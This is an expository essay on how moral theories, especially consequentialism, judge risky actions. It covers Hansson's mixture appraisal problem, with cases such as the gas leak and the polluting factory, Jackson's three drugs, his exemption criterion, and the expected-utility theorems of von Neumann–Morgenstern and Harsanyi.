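# The mixture appraisal problem: how consequentialist ethics values risky actions

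## Outcomes, probabilities and expected value

The mixture appraisal problem in moral philosophy is how to extend a theory that evaluates every action whose results are certain to actions that might have any of several results, each with some probability. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has been raising this problem for more than two decades. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) called it the "causal dilution problem" and argued that none of the main kinds of moral theory has an acceptable answer.

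Moral philosophers mostly argue over cases in which the outcome of each action is certain. In one, a trolley will certainly kill five people unless Abe turns it, in which case it will certainly kill one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* begins from cases like this and warns that the principles they suggest are hard to extend to uncertain ones. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, is it also wrong to do something that carries a minuscule chance of killing one, such as driving to work?

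The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. The best-known form of consequentialism is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad, counting everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "consequences" here include the act itself as well as everything it causes, which is broader than the ordinary meaning.

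An *outcome* is a complete description of what happens if someone takes an action and the world turns out a given way. A *mixture*, or *prospect*, is the set of possible outcomes of one action, each with its probability. A doctor who prescribes a drug that cures nine patients in ten and harms the tenth is choosing a mixture with a 0.9 chance of a cure and a 0.1 chance of harm. The mixture appraisal problem is to determine what a theory's judgments of known outcomes should imply about probabilistic mixtures of them.

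Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" if the agent knows the probabilities, and one "under uncertainty" if she does not. Hansson argues that almost no real decision outside games with dice and coins is made under risk, and that treating a decision this way already simplifies it. The probabilities can also differ depending on whether they are based on the agent's beliefs or on the evidence available to her. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism, Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it has gone rotten, though he would have noticed had he paid attention. Bob believed the meal was safe, but the evidence in front of him showed otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether his beliefs or the evidence should determine whether he acted wrongly, but most of the arguments about mixtures work either way.

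### Expected value

The standard way to put a single number on a mixture is its *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. For an action with three possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and values v₁, v₂ and v₃,

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

In an example from Hansson, 200 divers take part in an operation, and each has a probability of 0.001 of dying in it. Each diver contributes 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001 expected deaths, so the total is 0.2. If deaths are the only thing at stake and each has a value of −1, the expected value of the operation is −0.2.

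The expected 0.2 deaths is an average, roughly the number of deaths per operation over a very long series of such operations, and no single operation can produce it. The average is the same whether or not the deaths would cluster. If the divers' fates are independent, there is about an 82% chance that everyone comes back, and most of the remaining probability falls on a single death. If they all breathe from one supply, which has a 0.001 chance of failing and killing everybody, the operation will almost certainly kill nobody but might kill all 200.

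Safety analysts often call this number "the risk", which can be confusing because the word has several other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), or the event's probability (the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is about 50%). In the fourth sense, risk is the expected loss, which is the event's probability multiplied by its severity. The fifth sense comes from decision theory, where a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known.

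The fourth sense entered risk analysis through the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report that estimated the danger reactor accidents posed to the public. To compare reactors with other hazards, the study's director, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, and his team defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. For example, Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, so the risk to society was 50,000 deaths a year. Spread over 200 million people, that is a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 4,000 for each person. The team recognized that the definition assigns the same risk, one death a year, to one accident a year that kills one person and one accident in 10,000 years that kills 10,000 people. They remarked that society generally takes the second kind harder.

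The arithmetic was much older than the report. Rechard's *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types* dates it to about 1660, when the new theory of probability began to give the pricing of annuities and life insurance a sound basis. The 1975 study added the name and a very large worked example, which the NRC describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. Critics attacked the study harshly at first, and the NRC's later history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), reports that the Commission even disavowed the executive summary. The definition remained in use, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct meaning of the word.

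Researchers who study "risk perception" have often compared the "subjective risk" that people report with an "objective risk", which they equate with the expected loss. Hansson objects that this model may not capture everything essential about risk. If risk is simply expected loss, a person who cares about anything else, such as who bears the danger, seems to have misjudged a quantity, when she may instead disagree about what matters.

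### What happens and what could be expected

Consequentialists disagree about how to judge an action with uncertain results. Some judge it by its actual outcome, others by its expected value. PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism* calls these views "objective" and "subjective" consequentialism, respectively; "actual-outcome" and "expected-value" consequentialism are plainer names.

Hansson distinguishes them with an example. An engineer must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will fall. She decides not to reinforce it, the transport crosses, and the bridge holds.

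On the actual-outcome view she did the right thing, and reinforcing the bridge would have been wrong because it would have cost money and prevented nothing. On the expected-value view the verdict depends on figures that were available beforehand, so it is the same whether the bridge holds or falls. Let a collapse do damage L, and let reinforcement cost c and remove the danger completely. Leaving the bridge alone has an expected loss of half of L, so she ought to reinforce it whenever c is less than that. With a driver's life at stake, c would have to be enormous for leaving the bridge alone to be right.

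Hansson is surely right that the actual-outcome verdict goes against common moral intuitions. Its defenders can reply by separating rightness from blame, as some utilitarians do when a well-meant act turns out badly. In one example, Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home, and he dies when the bus has a freak accident. These utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but say nobody should blame her, because her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism calls this "blameless wrongdoing". Defenders can likewise say that the engineer at the bridge did the right thing and deserves blame for it, which sounds odd but is consistent.

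The more serious problem is that the view can't guide the engineer's choice. She has to choose before the transport crosses, when all she can know about either option, leaving the bridge alone or reinforcing it, is that it has an even chance of turning out to have been right. Hansson observes that in most cases nobody could know what is right or permitted, and ethics would need some other way to guide action. In *Word for Wednesday* (2003), the economist John Quiggin made the same objection to judging by actual consequences.

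Actual-outcome consequentialists can also appeal to a distinction many consequentialists draw between a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. For example, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure for most people may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Similarly, the actual-outcome theorist can keep her criterion and give the engineer a procedure, such as following the safety code. This is a fair answer to the charge that utilitarianism requires endless calculation, but it helps much less with the present problem, because somebody has to pick the procedure. The person who writes the safety code does not know which bridges will hold either. She needs a way to compare a 50% chance of collapse with the certain cost of reinforcement, and that is a comparison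 of mixtures.

A further worry about the criterion is that calling the engineer's choice right because of how things went requires comparing it with how things would have gone had she chosen differently. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek considers the foundations of objective consequentialism "highly dubious", and two of the three rescues he examines bring probabilities into the account of consequences.

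### Jackson's three drugs

A case in Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) shows why actual-outcome consequentialists can't solve the problem of uncertainty by adding a rule that an agent who cannot tell which act is right should choose the act most likely to be right.

Jill is a physician, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty sets the value of John's death at −100, a complete cure at +100 and a partial cure at +90. It treats the partial cure from A as certain, and B and C as equally likely to be the complete cure.

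| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Probability-weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +90 | +90 | 90 |
| B | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | +100 | 0 |

Jill should clearly prescribe A. But A is the only drug that is certain not to have the best result, so on the actual-outcome view it is certain to be wrong. B and C each have an even chance of being right. If Jill maximised her chance of doing the right thing, she would choose between B and C at random, with a 50% risk of killing a man to treat his rash.

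The patch leaves out the size of the possible mistakes. John ends up 10 points worse off with A than with the perfect cure, but 190 points worse off with the wrong one of B and C than with A. The weighted sum includes both the sizes and the probabilities, and it responds sensibly to evidence. If Jill learned something that made B more likely to be the cure, B would have a higher weighted sum than A only once she was more than 95% sure that B was the cure.

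Jackson's example shows that a usable theory has to weigh possible outcomes before anyone knows which will come about, but not that it has to use that particular sum. Maximin, which ranks each option by its worst possible result, also selects drug A, since A's worst result is +90 and the others' is −100. Utilitarianism does not settle which rule to use either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk points out, a utilitarian in the broad sense could evaluate uncertain options by their actual results, or in principle by maximin.

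### Utility, and judging before or after

The encyclopedia's figures for the three drugs are *utilities*, and expected utility differs slightly from expected value. Expected value averages a measure of how good each outcome is, such as its total welfare. Expected utility averages numbers chosen to represent a ranking of prospects, and any ranking that satisfies certain axioms can be represented this way.

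Maximising expected utility can mean choosing an option with less expected welfare. Suppose the choice is between 100 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 210 units or none. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 105 units against 100. But a utilitarian may let utility be any increasing function of total welfare. If she uses the square root, the certain option has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 7.2, so she chooses the certain option.

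The other distinction is between judging *ex ante*, by people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves, and judging *ex post*, by how things end up for them. Before the dive, Hansson's 200 divers have equal prospects, each with a 999 in 1,000 chance of coming back. Afterwards they may be unequal, with one dead and 199 alive. Someone who evaluates risks ex post can still give advice before the dive, by judging each possible outcome as if it had happened and weighting each judgment by the outcome's probability.

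## Hansson's argument that the value of outcomes does not settle the value of risks

Jill's three drugs are an easy case for expected value, because a single patient bears all the danger and gets all the benefit. Hansson is more interested in actions that endanger one person to benefit another. He argues that the probabilities and values of the possible outcomes are not enough to judge such actions.

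Hansson states the underlying problem in two forms. In the general form, we know a moral theory's judgments of things whose properties are settled, and we have to work out what a generalised version of the theory implies about things whose properties nobody can settle beforehand. These things are mostly actions and their outcomes, and a judgment can be that something is forbidden, permitted, required, good, or better than something else. A new chemical whose toxicity nobody has measured raises this general problem. The probabilistic form is the same problem restricted to mixtures, as in the case of the divers with their 0.001 chance of death.

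The problem's original name, "causal dilution", also fitted a different difficulty, in which an action is only one of several causes of an outcome, and Hansson had to set that difficulty aside in a note. In his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he switched to "mixture appraisal problem". In the chapter *Difficulties for Moral Theories*, he remarks that few people have tried to apply moral theories systematically to risk, so he has few attempts to assess and must work out what the theories would be capable of. He can therefore report that he has found no acceptable solution, but he has not proved that none exists.

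### The derivation principle

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. By the usual division of labour, moral philosophers judge actions whose outcomes are certain, and decision theorists extend those judgments to uncertain actions without adding any moral values of their own.
2. The extension works only if the *derivation principle* is true: the values of the possible outcomes, together with their probabilities, fix the value of the mixture.
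3. Some risky actions differ morally in ways that the values and probabilities of their outcomes do not explain.
4. So the derivation principle is false, and a complete set of judgments about known outcomes still leaves open how to judge risks.
5. Moral philosophers therefore have to judge risky actions directly and can't leave the job to decision theorists.

The derivation principle covers much more than expected value. Maximin satisfies it too, since it uses the values of the outcomes and ignores the probabilities. So does any formula that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. If the counterexamples in step 3 work, a consequentialist can't answer them by swapping expected value for a more cautious formula.

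The derivation principle is also stricter than a common axiom of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty calls "stochasticism". Under stochasticism, which options are permissible depends only on their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. This allows differences between equally good outcomes, such as who dies, to affect which options are permissible. The derivation principle does not, because the only feature of an outcome it uses is its value.

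One of Hansson's reasons for doubting the principle doesn't depend on any particular case. Deriving judgments of mixtures from judgments of known outcomes makes sense if the latter are more reliable, and he sees no good reason to think they always are. In many contexts people have more experience with uncertain things than with certain ones, so it would be odd to discard their judgments about uncertain things and derive new ones from their judgments about certainties. He would rather adjust both sets of judgments until they fit together better, which he calls "consolidative reasoning".

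Decision theorists could fairly reply that many of them already start from mixtures, since they derive utilities from a ranking of prospects. But the derivation works only if the ranking obeys their axioms, which include stochasticism. If someone thinks consent matters but leaves it out of her descriptions of the outcomes, she may well violate stochasticism. The dispute is then whether she ought to obey it, which is as much a moral question as a technical one.

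### The brick, the factory and the gas leak

Three of Hansson's cases bear on step 3, but not equally. One way to sort them is to replace the probabilities with certainties and see whether each complaint remains. If it remains in full, it concerns how a theory values outcomes, and if it disappears, it concerns risk itself.

Hansson compares two acts in his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person throws a brick from a high building onto someone below. Another throws a brick from a high building without checking that nobody is underneath. Hansson thinks it is not obvious how a probability calculus could express the moral difference between these acts.

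Someone who aims is presumably much more likely to hit, so the aimed throw already has a lower expected value. Expected value also explains what is wrong with the careless throw, since looking down first takes almost no effort. Isolating the intention requires equal probabilities. Suppose the aimer is a poor shot with a one in ten chance of killing his target, and the careless thrower has a one in ten chance of killing somebody he hasn't noticed. Both acts lead to one death or none, with the same probabilities, yet one looks like attempted murder and the other like gross carelessness.

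In a version of the case where both deaths are certain, the aimer kills his target, and the other man throws his brick to be rid of it, knowing that it will kill somebody he has nothing against. Many people would still see a difference between killing on purpose and killing as a known side effect, but that part of the complaint is an old objection to consequentialism and has nothing to do with risk. The other man is no longer careless in the same way, because he knows that his brick will hit someone and so hasn't failed to check. This sort of carelessness requires uncertainty, so a theory built entirely from cases with known outcomes will contain no judgment of it.

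The polluting factory is weaker evidence. Its total economic advantages to the Swedish population outweigh the total health risks from its pollution, but the people who live nearby bear all of those risks and receive a much smaller share of the advantages. Hansson gives no figures, but suppose the factory is worth 10 kronor to each of 10 million Swedes, and its pollution does expected harm worth 50,000 kronor to each of 1,000 neighbours. A standard risk–benefit analysis would favour the factory because the total gain of 100 million kronor exceeds the total expected harm of 50 million. The analysis leaves out each neighbour's expected net loss of 49,990 kronor.

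This looks unfair, but it would look just as unfair with no risk involved. If the pollution were certain to give every neighbour a chronic cough, and the cough were as bad as a loss of 50,000 kronor, the totals and the complaint would be the same. The apparent unfairness comes from adding gains and losses across people without regard to who gets which, and Hansson notes that expected utility shares this feature with ordinary utilitarianism. A consequentialist who agrees with him about the factory can keep the derivation principle by counting an outcome as worse when its burdens fall on a few people, and then taking expected values as before.

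The gas leak is the most important of the three. A serious leak has started in the machine room of a chemical factory, and someone must choose at once between two responses. The first is to send in the only person at hand who is competent to do the repair. He could finish the necessary work, but there is a 0.9 probability that the gas would then explode and kill him. The second is to release gas into the surroundings. The repairman would then face no particular danger, but each of 10,000 people nearby would have a 0.001 probability of dying from the poison.

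| Option | People at risk | Each person's probability of death | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send in the repairman | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Release the gas | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

Sending in the repairman has by far the higher expected value. Hansson adds that it is also a fairly safe way to minimise the actual number of deaths. He is right if the neighbours' fates are independent, because the chance that the gas kills nobody is then about 1 in 22,000, and it will very probably kill between 4 and 16 people. If the neighbours instead all lived or died together, like the divers on a shared air supply, he would be wrong, because releasing the gas would almost certainly kill nobody.

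Hansson's conclusion about the case is modest. He does not say that releasing the gas is right. He says that a rational decision-maker *may* refuse to send the man in, so as not to treat one individual unfairly and infringe his rights. Many readers will still think that he should go, since nine expected deaths are a high price for fairness. Hansson's later version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a closer contest. There the choice is between one person with a 0.9 probability of death and a hundred people with 0.01 each, or 0.9 expected deaths against 1. Spreading the danger now costs only a tenth of an expected death, and the expected-value rule still forbids it. (The same entry complains that the rule also forbids extra caution about large disasters.)

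Suppose next that the repairman is certain to die if he goes in, and that the gas is certain to kill ten particular neighbours if he doesn't. The choice is now one death against ten, much as in the trolley cases. The repairman can still complain about rights, since he can object that nobody has the right to order him to his death for the sake of others. His complaint about fairness mostly goes away, because each of the ten neighbours now has as much to lose as he does. In the original case, his risk is 900 times that of any neighbour, so nobody else has nearly as much to lose.

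In this case, then, only the concentration of danger on one person depends on risk. We can isolate this factor by supposing that the repairman is certain to die if he goes in, and that the gas is certain to kill exactly one of the 10,000 neighbours, each with an equal chance of dying. Every possible outcome then contains one death, and if all lives count equally, every outcome is equally bad. The derivation principle therefore implies that the two options are equally bad too, whichever formula one uses. Anyone who thinks it even slightly fairer to spread the danger, apart from the repairman's rights, must reject the principle or count the unfairness as part of the outcome. Hansson concedes that outcomes could in principle include intentions and infringed rights, but maintains that they would still leave out risk-taking itself.

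### Risk as a noun and as a verb

The derivation principle treats a risk as an object with a size. Hansson replies that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, so risks don't simply exist. If a man gambles with a life to make a fortune, it matters morally whether the life is his own or somebody else's, even if the probability of death and the size of the fortune are the same. A moral analysis of risk should therefore deal more with the act of risking than with the risk as an object.

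Hansson thinks part of the dispute over nuclear power arose because supporters emphasised how small the risks were, while opponents objected to the very act of risking an improbable calamity. If he is right, better estimates than those in the *Reactor Safety Study* would not have ended the dispute, because some opponents were not objecting to the estimates. Hansson admits that the verb "to risk" also needs clarifying. He leaves open whether risking an outcome requires making it more probable or contributing to its cause, and whether a person can risk an outcome she could not have foreseen.

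Agency, intention and consent also matter when outcomes are certain. Killing oneself for money differs from killing someone else for money, even if both deaths are certain. So most of what a description of outcomes leaves out is what critics have long said consequentialism leaves out. Hansson thinks these critics are in no better position than consequentialists. Their theories already have room for rights and consent, but in his view they have no way to extend their judgments from harms that are certain to harms that are only probable.

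In the 2013 book, Hansson looks for a common cause, and in *Back to Basics* he blames an outdated view of causality. He argues that moral philosophers largely took this view from decision theory and that it does not fit what is known about the physical world. In 2004 he had written that ethics "still lives in a Newtonian world", but by 2013 he was calling its view of causality "pre-Newtonian".

### Rights, duties and contracts

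The political philosopher Robert Nozick posed the problem for rights in 1974. If causing a certain harm would violate someone's rights, how small a probability of that harm also violates them?

The strictest answer is that any probability does. A person's right not to be killed would then include a right that nobody increase her chance of death, even slightly. Hansson rejects this because it would make human society impossible. For example, anyone who drives a car in a town slightly raises the chance that one of its residents will die.

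A natural alternative is a probability threshold below which the right lapses. Nozick had already found this unconvincing. In the tradition of rights theory he was discussing, even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. That tradition sets no minimum size for a harm that is certain, so it is unclear why it should set a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm need not be treated like a small harm. But he argues that rights theorists protect individuals so uncompromisingly that their theory gives no principled basis for setting a minimum size or a minimum probability, and they would have to justify the threshold on other grounds. Thresholds also have trouble with repetition. An act with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone might fall below the threshold, but 10,000 such independent acts have about a 63% chance of killing at least one person.

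Duty-based theories face the same difficulty with prohibitions that rights-based theories face with rights. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, gives the example of Kant's rule that people must never use others merely as means to an end. It is unclear what a Kantian should think of an act with a 1% probability of breaking this rule. The Kantian could treat the act as no better than one that is certain to break it, or could look for a probability too low to worry about. Hansson suspects that any sensible limit will depend on probabilities and on the benefits of taking the risk, neither of which is part of the theory.

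Contract theories, which test rules by whether everyone concerned would agree to them, look more promising, because people can agree to risks as well as to certainties. But if everyone must actually agree, everyone has a veto. Hansson's neighbours could stop him from driving, and he could stop them from heating their houses with coal, since the fumes endanger his health.

If the agreement is hypothetical, its content depends on how the imagined parties deal with uncertainty. In the best-known versions, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. John Rawls assumed that they know nothing about their chances, and concluded that they would choose by maximin, making the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed that they have an equal chance of being anyone, so if a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each party has a 20%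 chance of being one. He concluded that they would maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk objects that ignorance of one's place in society is quite unlike the uncertainty people face about actual dangers. Hansson also objects that if the parties agree only because they all use the same decision rule, that rule settles how to treat risks and the contract adds nothing.

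These criticisms are less damaging to consequentialism than one might expect. Van de Poel calls utilitarianism an exception among traditional moral theories because it has a worked-out way of handling uncertainty about facts. Hansson finds this method unacceptable, but he argues against the other theories on the grounds that he has not found a method for them at all. A single good proposal from a rights theorist or a contract theorist would therefore undo that part of his argument.

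### A right against risk, and when it gives way

Hansson proposes to replace the question with what he calls the *exemption problem*. He starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed by other people to the risk of harm to one's health or property. The problem is to determine when something weightier overrides this right. He insists that an overridden right is not cancelled, so it might still, for example, leave a driver with a duty to take care.

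Hansson reaches his solution by correcting one rule after another. He starts with the rule that nobody should face a risk unless a benefit outweighs it. That permits the polluting factory, because the benefit can go to somebody else. Requiring that the person at risk receive the outweighing benefit protects the neighbours, but it would end car traffic, since a stranger's driving does not benefit the people it endangers.

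Traffic becomes permissible again if the rule allows for exchange. Each resident accepts the danger from other people's cars and in return may drive a car herself. But not every exchange involves the same risk on both sides. A person may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people who live near a distant factory use those products and she buys what their factory makes. To cover such cases, Hansson widens the rule so that a risk is allowed only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

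The rule needs one last correction, because it would allow any system that works to everyone's advantage, however unequally. In a society with two classes of workers, for example, the upper class might lead a protected life and benefit greatly, while the lower class does the dangerous jobs and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of justice. His final criterion is that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of an *equitable* social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage.

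The usual criterion in risk analysis is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total probability-weighted harms. The main difference is that under Hansson's criterion, a company that wants to expose Ms Smith to a risk has to show that it is acceptable for *Ms Smith* to bear that risk, rather than that the risk is acceptable as such. The factory's owners could not do this by pointing to the gains of people in other parts of Sweden. They would have to compensate the neighbours, or show that the neighbours get a fair return from risks that other people bear.

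Other writers have taken up the proposal, though it is far from the consensus. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, discusses it alongside the ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. The proposal would make a difference to the assessment of such experiments, because an escaped virus could infect people who have no share in the benefits of the research. Van de Poel lists it as one of nine criteria for acceptable risk. Other criteria on his list are that the exposed person has given informed consent, that the risk does not reduce her overall freedom, and that it does not give someone arbitrary power over her safe options.

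The 2004 version uses "unless", which states only a necessary condition, so it can be used to reject risks but not to approve them. The 2003 version that van de Poel quotes uses "if and only if", which makes membership in an equitable and advantageous system sufficient as well. Hansson is more cautious in his more recent statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he offers the exchange of risks as part of a solution and adds that the system may have to compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

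Hansson leaves two terms unspecified, "equitable" and "advantage", and much depends on how they are defined. If advantage is measured against life outside society, as in the example of the two classes, nearly every system works to nearly everyone's advantage, so his criterion depends almost entirely on the meaning of "equitable". To find out whether a system benefits Ms Smith, someone also has to weigh her small chances of illness or death against her more certain gains, which is a mixture appraisal. Hansson has removed the adding-up across different people, which he most objected to, but he still needs some way to value one person's prospects, and expected value is an obvious candidate.

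The criterion is less helpful for the gas leak than for the factory. Both options expose somebody to a large risk that they have a right not to bear. Hansson reports that the thresholds usually proposed for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, while each neighbour would face a risk of 1 in 1,000. The repairman would face a 0.9 probability of death, which is hardly to his advantage either, unless one judges the whole system of rules for such emergencies from a time before anybody knew who would be called on to do the repair.

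## Why many consequentialists use expected value

Hansson criticises rights theorists and contract theorists for having no method of extending their judgments to risk. Consequentialists have such a method, and they can defend it with a theorem. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking of prospects obeys a few modest-looking rules ranks them as if she were maximising expected utility. This theorem is the best reason to think that a principled way to value mixtures already exists. But it proves less than consequentialists need, so they have tried to fill the gap with a later theorem by John Harsanyi and the mathematics of repeated gambles.

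### The four axioms

The rules, or axioms, apply to any ranking of prospects, whether it records what somebody prefers or which prospects are better.

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers doubt that a rational person must have a view about this. Most decision theorists require only that she could fill any gaps in her ranking without violating the other axioms.

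*Transitivity* requires that if Bangkok is at least as good a holiday as Amsterdam, and Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. Suppose a traveller accepts the first two comparisons but prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. She would swap a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, then pay to get the Amsterdam ticket back. Decision theorists call her a "money pump" because a dealer could repeat the cycle until her money ran out.

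*Continuity* requires that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. For example, if $20 is better than $10 and $10 is better than death, there must be a chance of death so small that a gamble between $20 and death is exactly as good as $10 for certain. People accept small risks of death for smaller gains when they cross busy roads, even though this implication sounds callous.

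*Independence* requires that improving one part of a prospect improves the whole, whatever the other parts are. If Bangkok is better than Amsterdam, then a ticket that gives Bangkok on heads and Cardiff on tails is better than one that gives Amsterdam on heads and Cardiff on tails. Both tickets give Cardiff on tails, so that outcome should not affect the comparison. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* states the idea as the principle that an outcome independent of a choice should not affect it. This is the most disputed of the four axioms, and many people violate it in a well-known pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

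### What the theorem proves

If a ranking of prospects satisfies all four axioms, then there is a way to give each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, such that

prospect A ranks at least as high as prospect B if and only if the sum of p(o) × u(o) over A's outcomes is at least as large as the same sum over B's.

The numbers u are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other set that works has the form a × u + b, where a and b are constants and a > 0.

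To assign utilities to the holidays, we can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. We then find the gamble between these two that the traveller considers exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is 0.75.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure the utilities of outcomes, rather than deriving judgments about gambles from judgments about certain outcomes. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows that a ranking of the outcomes alone would not have been enough to evaluate the gambles. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, she should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking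 is the same but she should leave it, because taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

Hansson similarly writes that one set of preferences over outcomes that are certain may be compatible with several conflicting sets of preferences over uncertain ones. The decision theorists agree with him on this point. The axioms add consistency, so once someone has ranked enough gambles to fix the utilities, her ranking of all the others follows.

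### Bernoulli's hypothesis

A consequentialist who uses expected value makes the stronger claim that the value of a prospect is its expected *goodness*. This requires utility to measure how good outcomes are, so that a gain with twice the utility is twice the gain in goodness. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls this assumption "Bernoulli's Hypothesis", after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738.

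Bernoulli showed that a rational person may prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing, because a second $100 may do her less good than the first. He did not consider that she might be just as cautious about the good itself. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours someone spends thinking about philosophy. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that one hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this unattractive because the risk-free hour may well be better.

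The four axioms allow the cautious view, since the utilitarian who used the square root of total welfare as her utility satisfies all of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with their squares, and then describe the same person as maximising the expected *square root* of her utility. The original scale is more convenient, but that isn't evidence that it measures welfare.

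The theorem therefore supports ranking prospects as if you were maximising some utility function, but it takes a further argument to show that you should maximise expected goodness. Broome thinks many economists missed this difference because they used "utility" both for a person's good and for the numbers that represent her preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had argued for utilitarianism by considering what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In 1955, he published a second argument. Broome's version of it has three premises about which prospects are better for each person and which are better overall.

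1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms too.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, it is better overall.

The third premise is ex ante Pareto, which some philosophers reject because they care about how equal people end up. Broome defends the other two in *The Coherence of Good* (1991), which argues that the axioms describe the structure of betterness as well as preference.

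Harsanyi proved that if all three premises hold and the population is fixed, the overall value of a prospect is the sum of its utilities for the individuals, on suitably chosen scales. The result is a sum even though none of the premises mentions addition.

Take two divers, Ann and Ben, and give each a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying. If they share an air supply, there is an even chance that both survive or both die. If they have separate supplies, of which exactly one is faulty, there is an even chance that only Ann survives or only Ben does. Either way each has an expected utility of ½, so by the third premise the two arrangements are equally good overall. By the second premise, the overall value of each arrangement is an average of the overall utilities, V, of its outcomes. Hence

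½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Ben only).

If we set V(neither) at 0, this becomes V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Ben only). Saving Ann adds the same amount whether or not Ben survives.

### Is it utilitarianism?

Harsanyi thought his theorem proved utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it adds up utilities, whereas utilitarians add up wellbeing, and John Weymark later formalized the objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered the theorem "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept the criticism without examining it much, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

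Suppose, for example, that Ann's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of their wellbeing. Then an even chance of 1 or 81 units of wellbeing is exactly as good for Ann as 25 units for certain, since the average of the square roots of 1 and 81 is 5, the square root of 25. By Harsanyi's theorem, a society in which Ann has 1 unit and Ben has 81 is also exactly as good as one in which each has 25, since 1 + 9 = 5 + 5. A utilitarian would call the first society much better, because it contains 82 units of wellbeing rather than 50. Here the theorem leads to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It also implies that inequality is bad to exactly the degree that risk to a person's wellbeing is bad. Broome calls this result "remarkable and surprising", since fairness seems relevant to inequality but not to one person's gamble with her own good.

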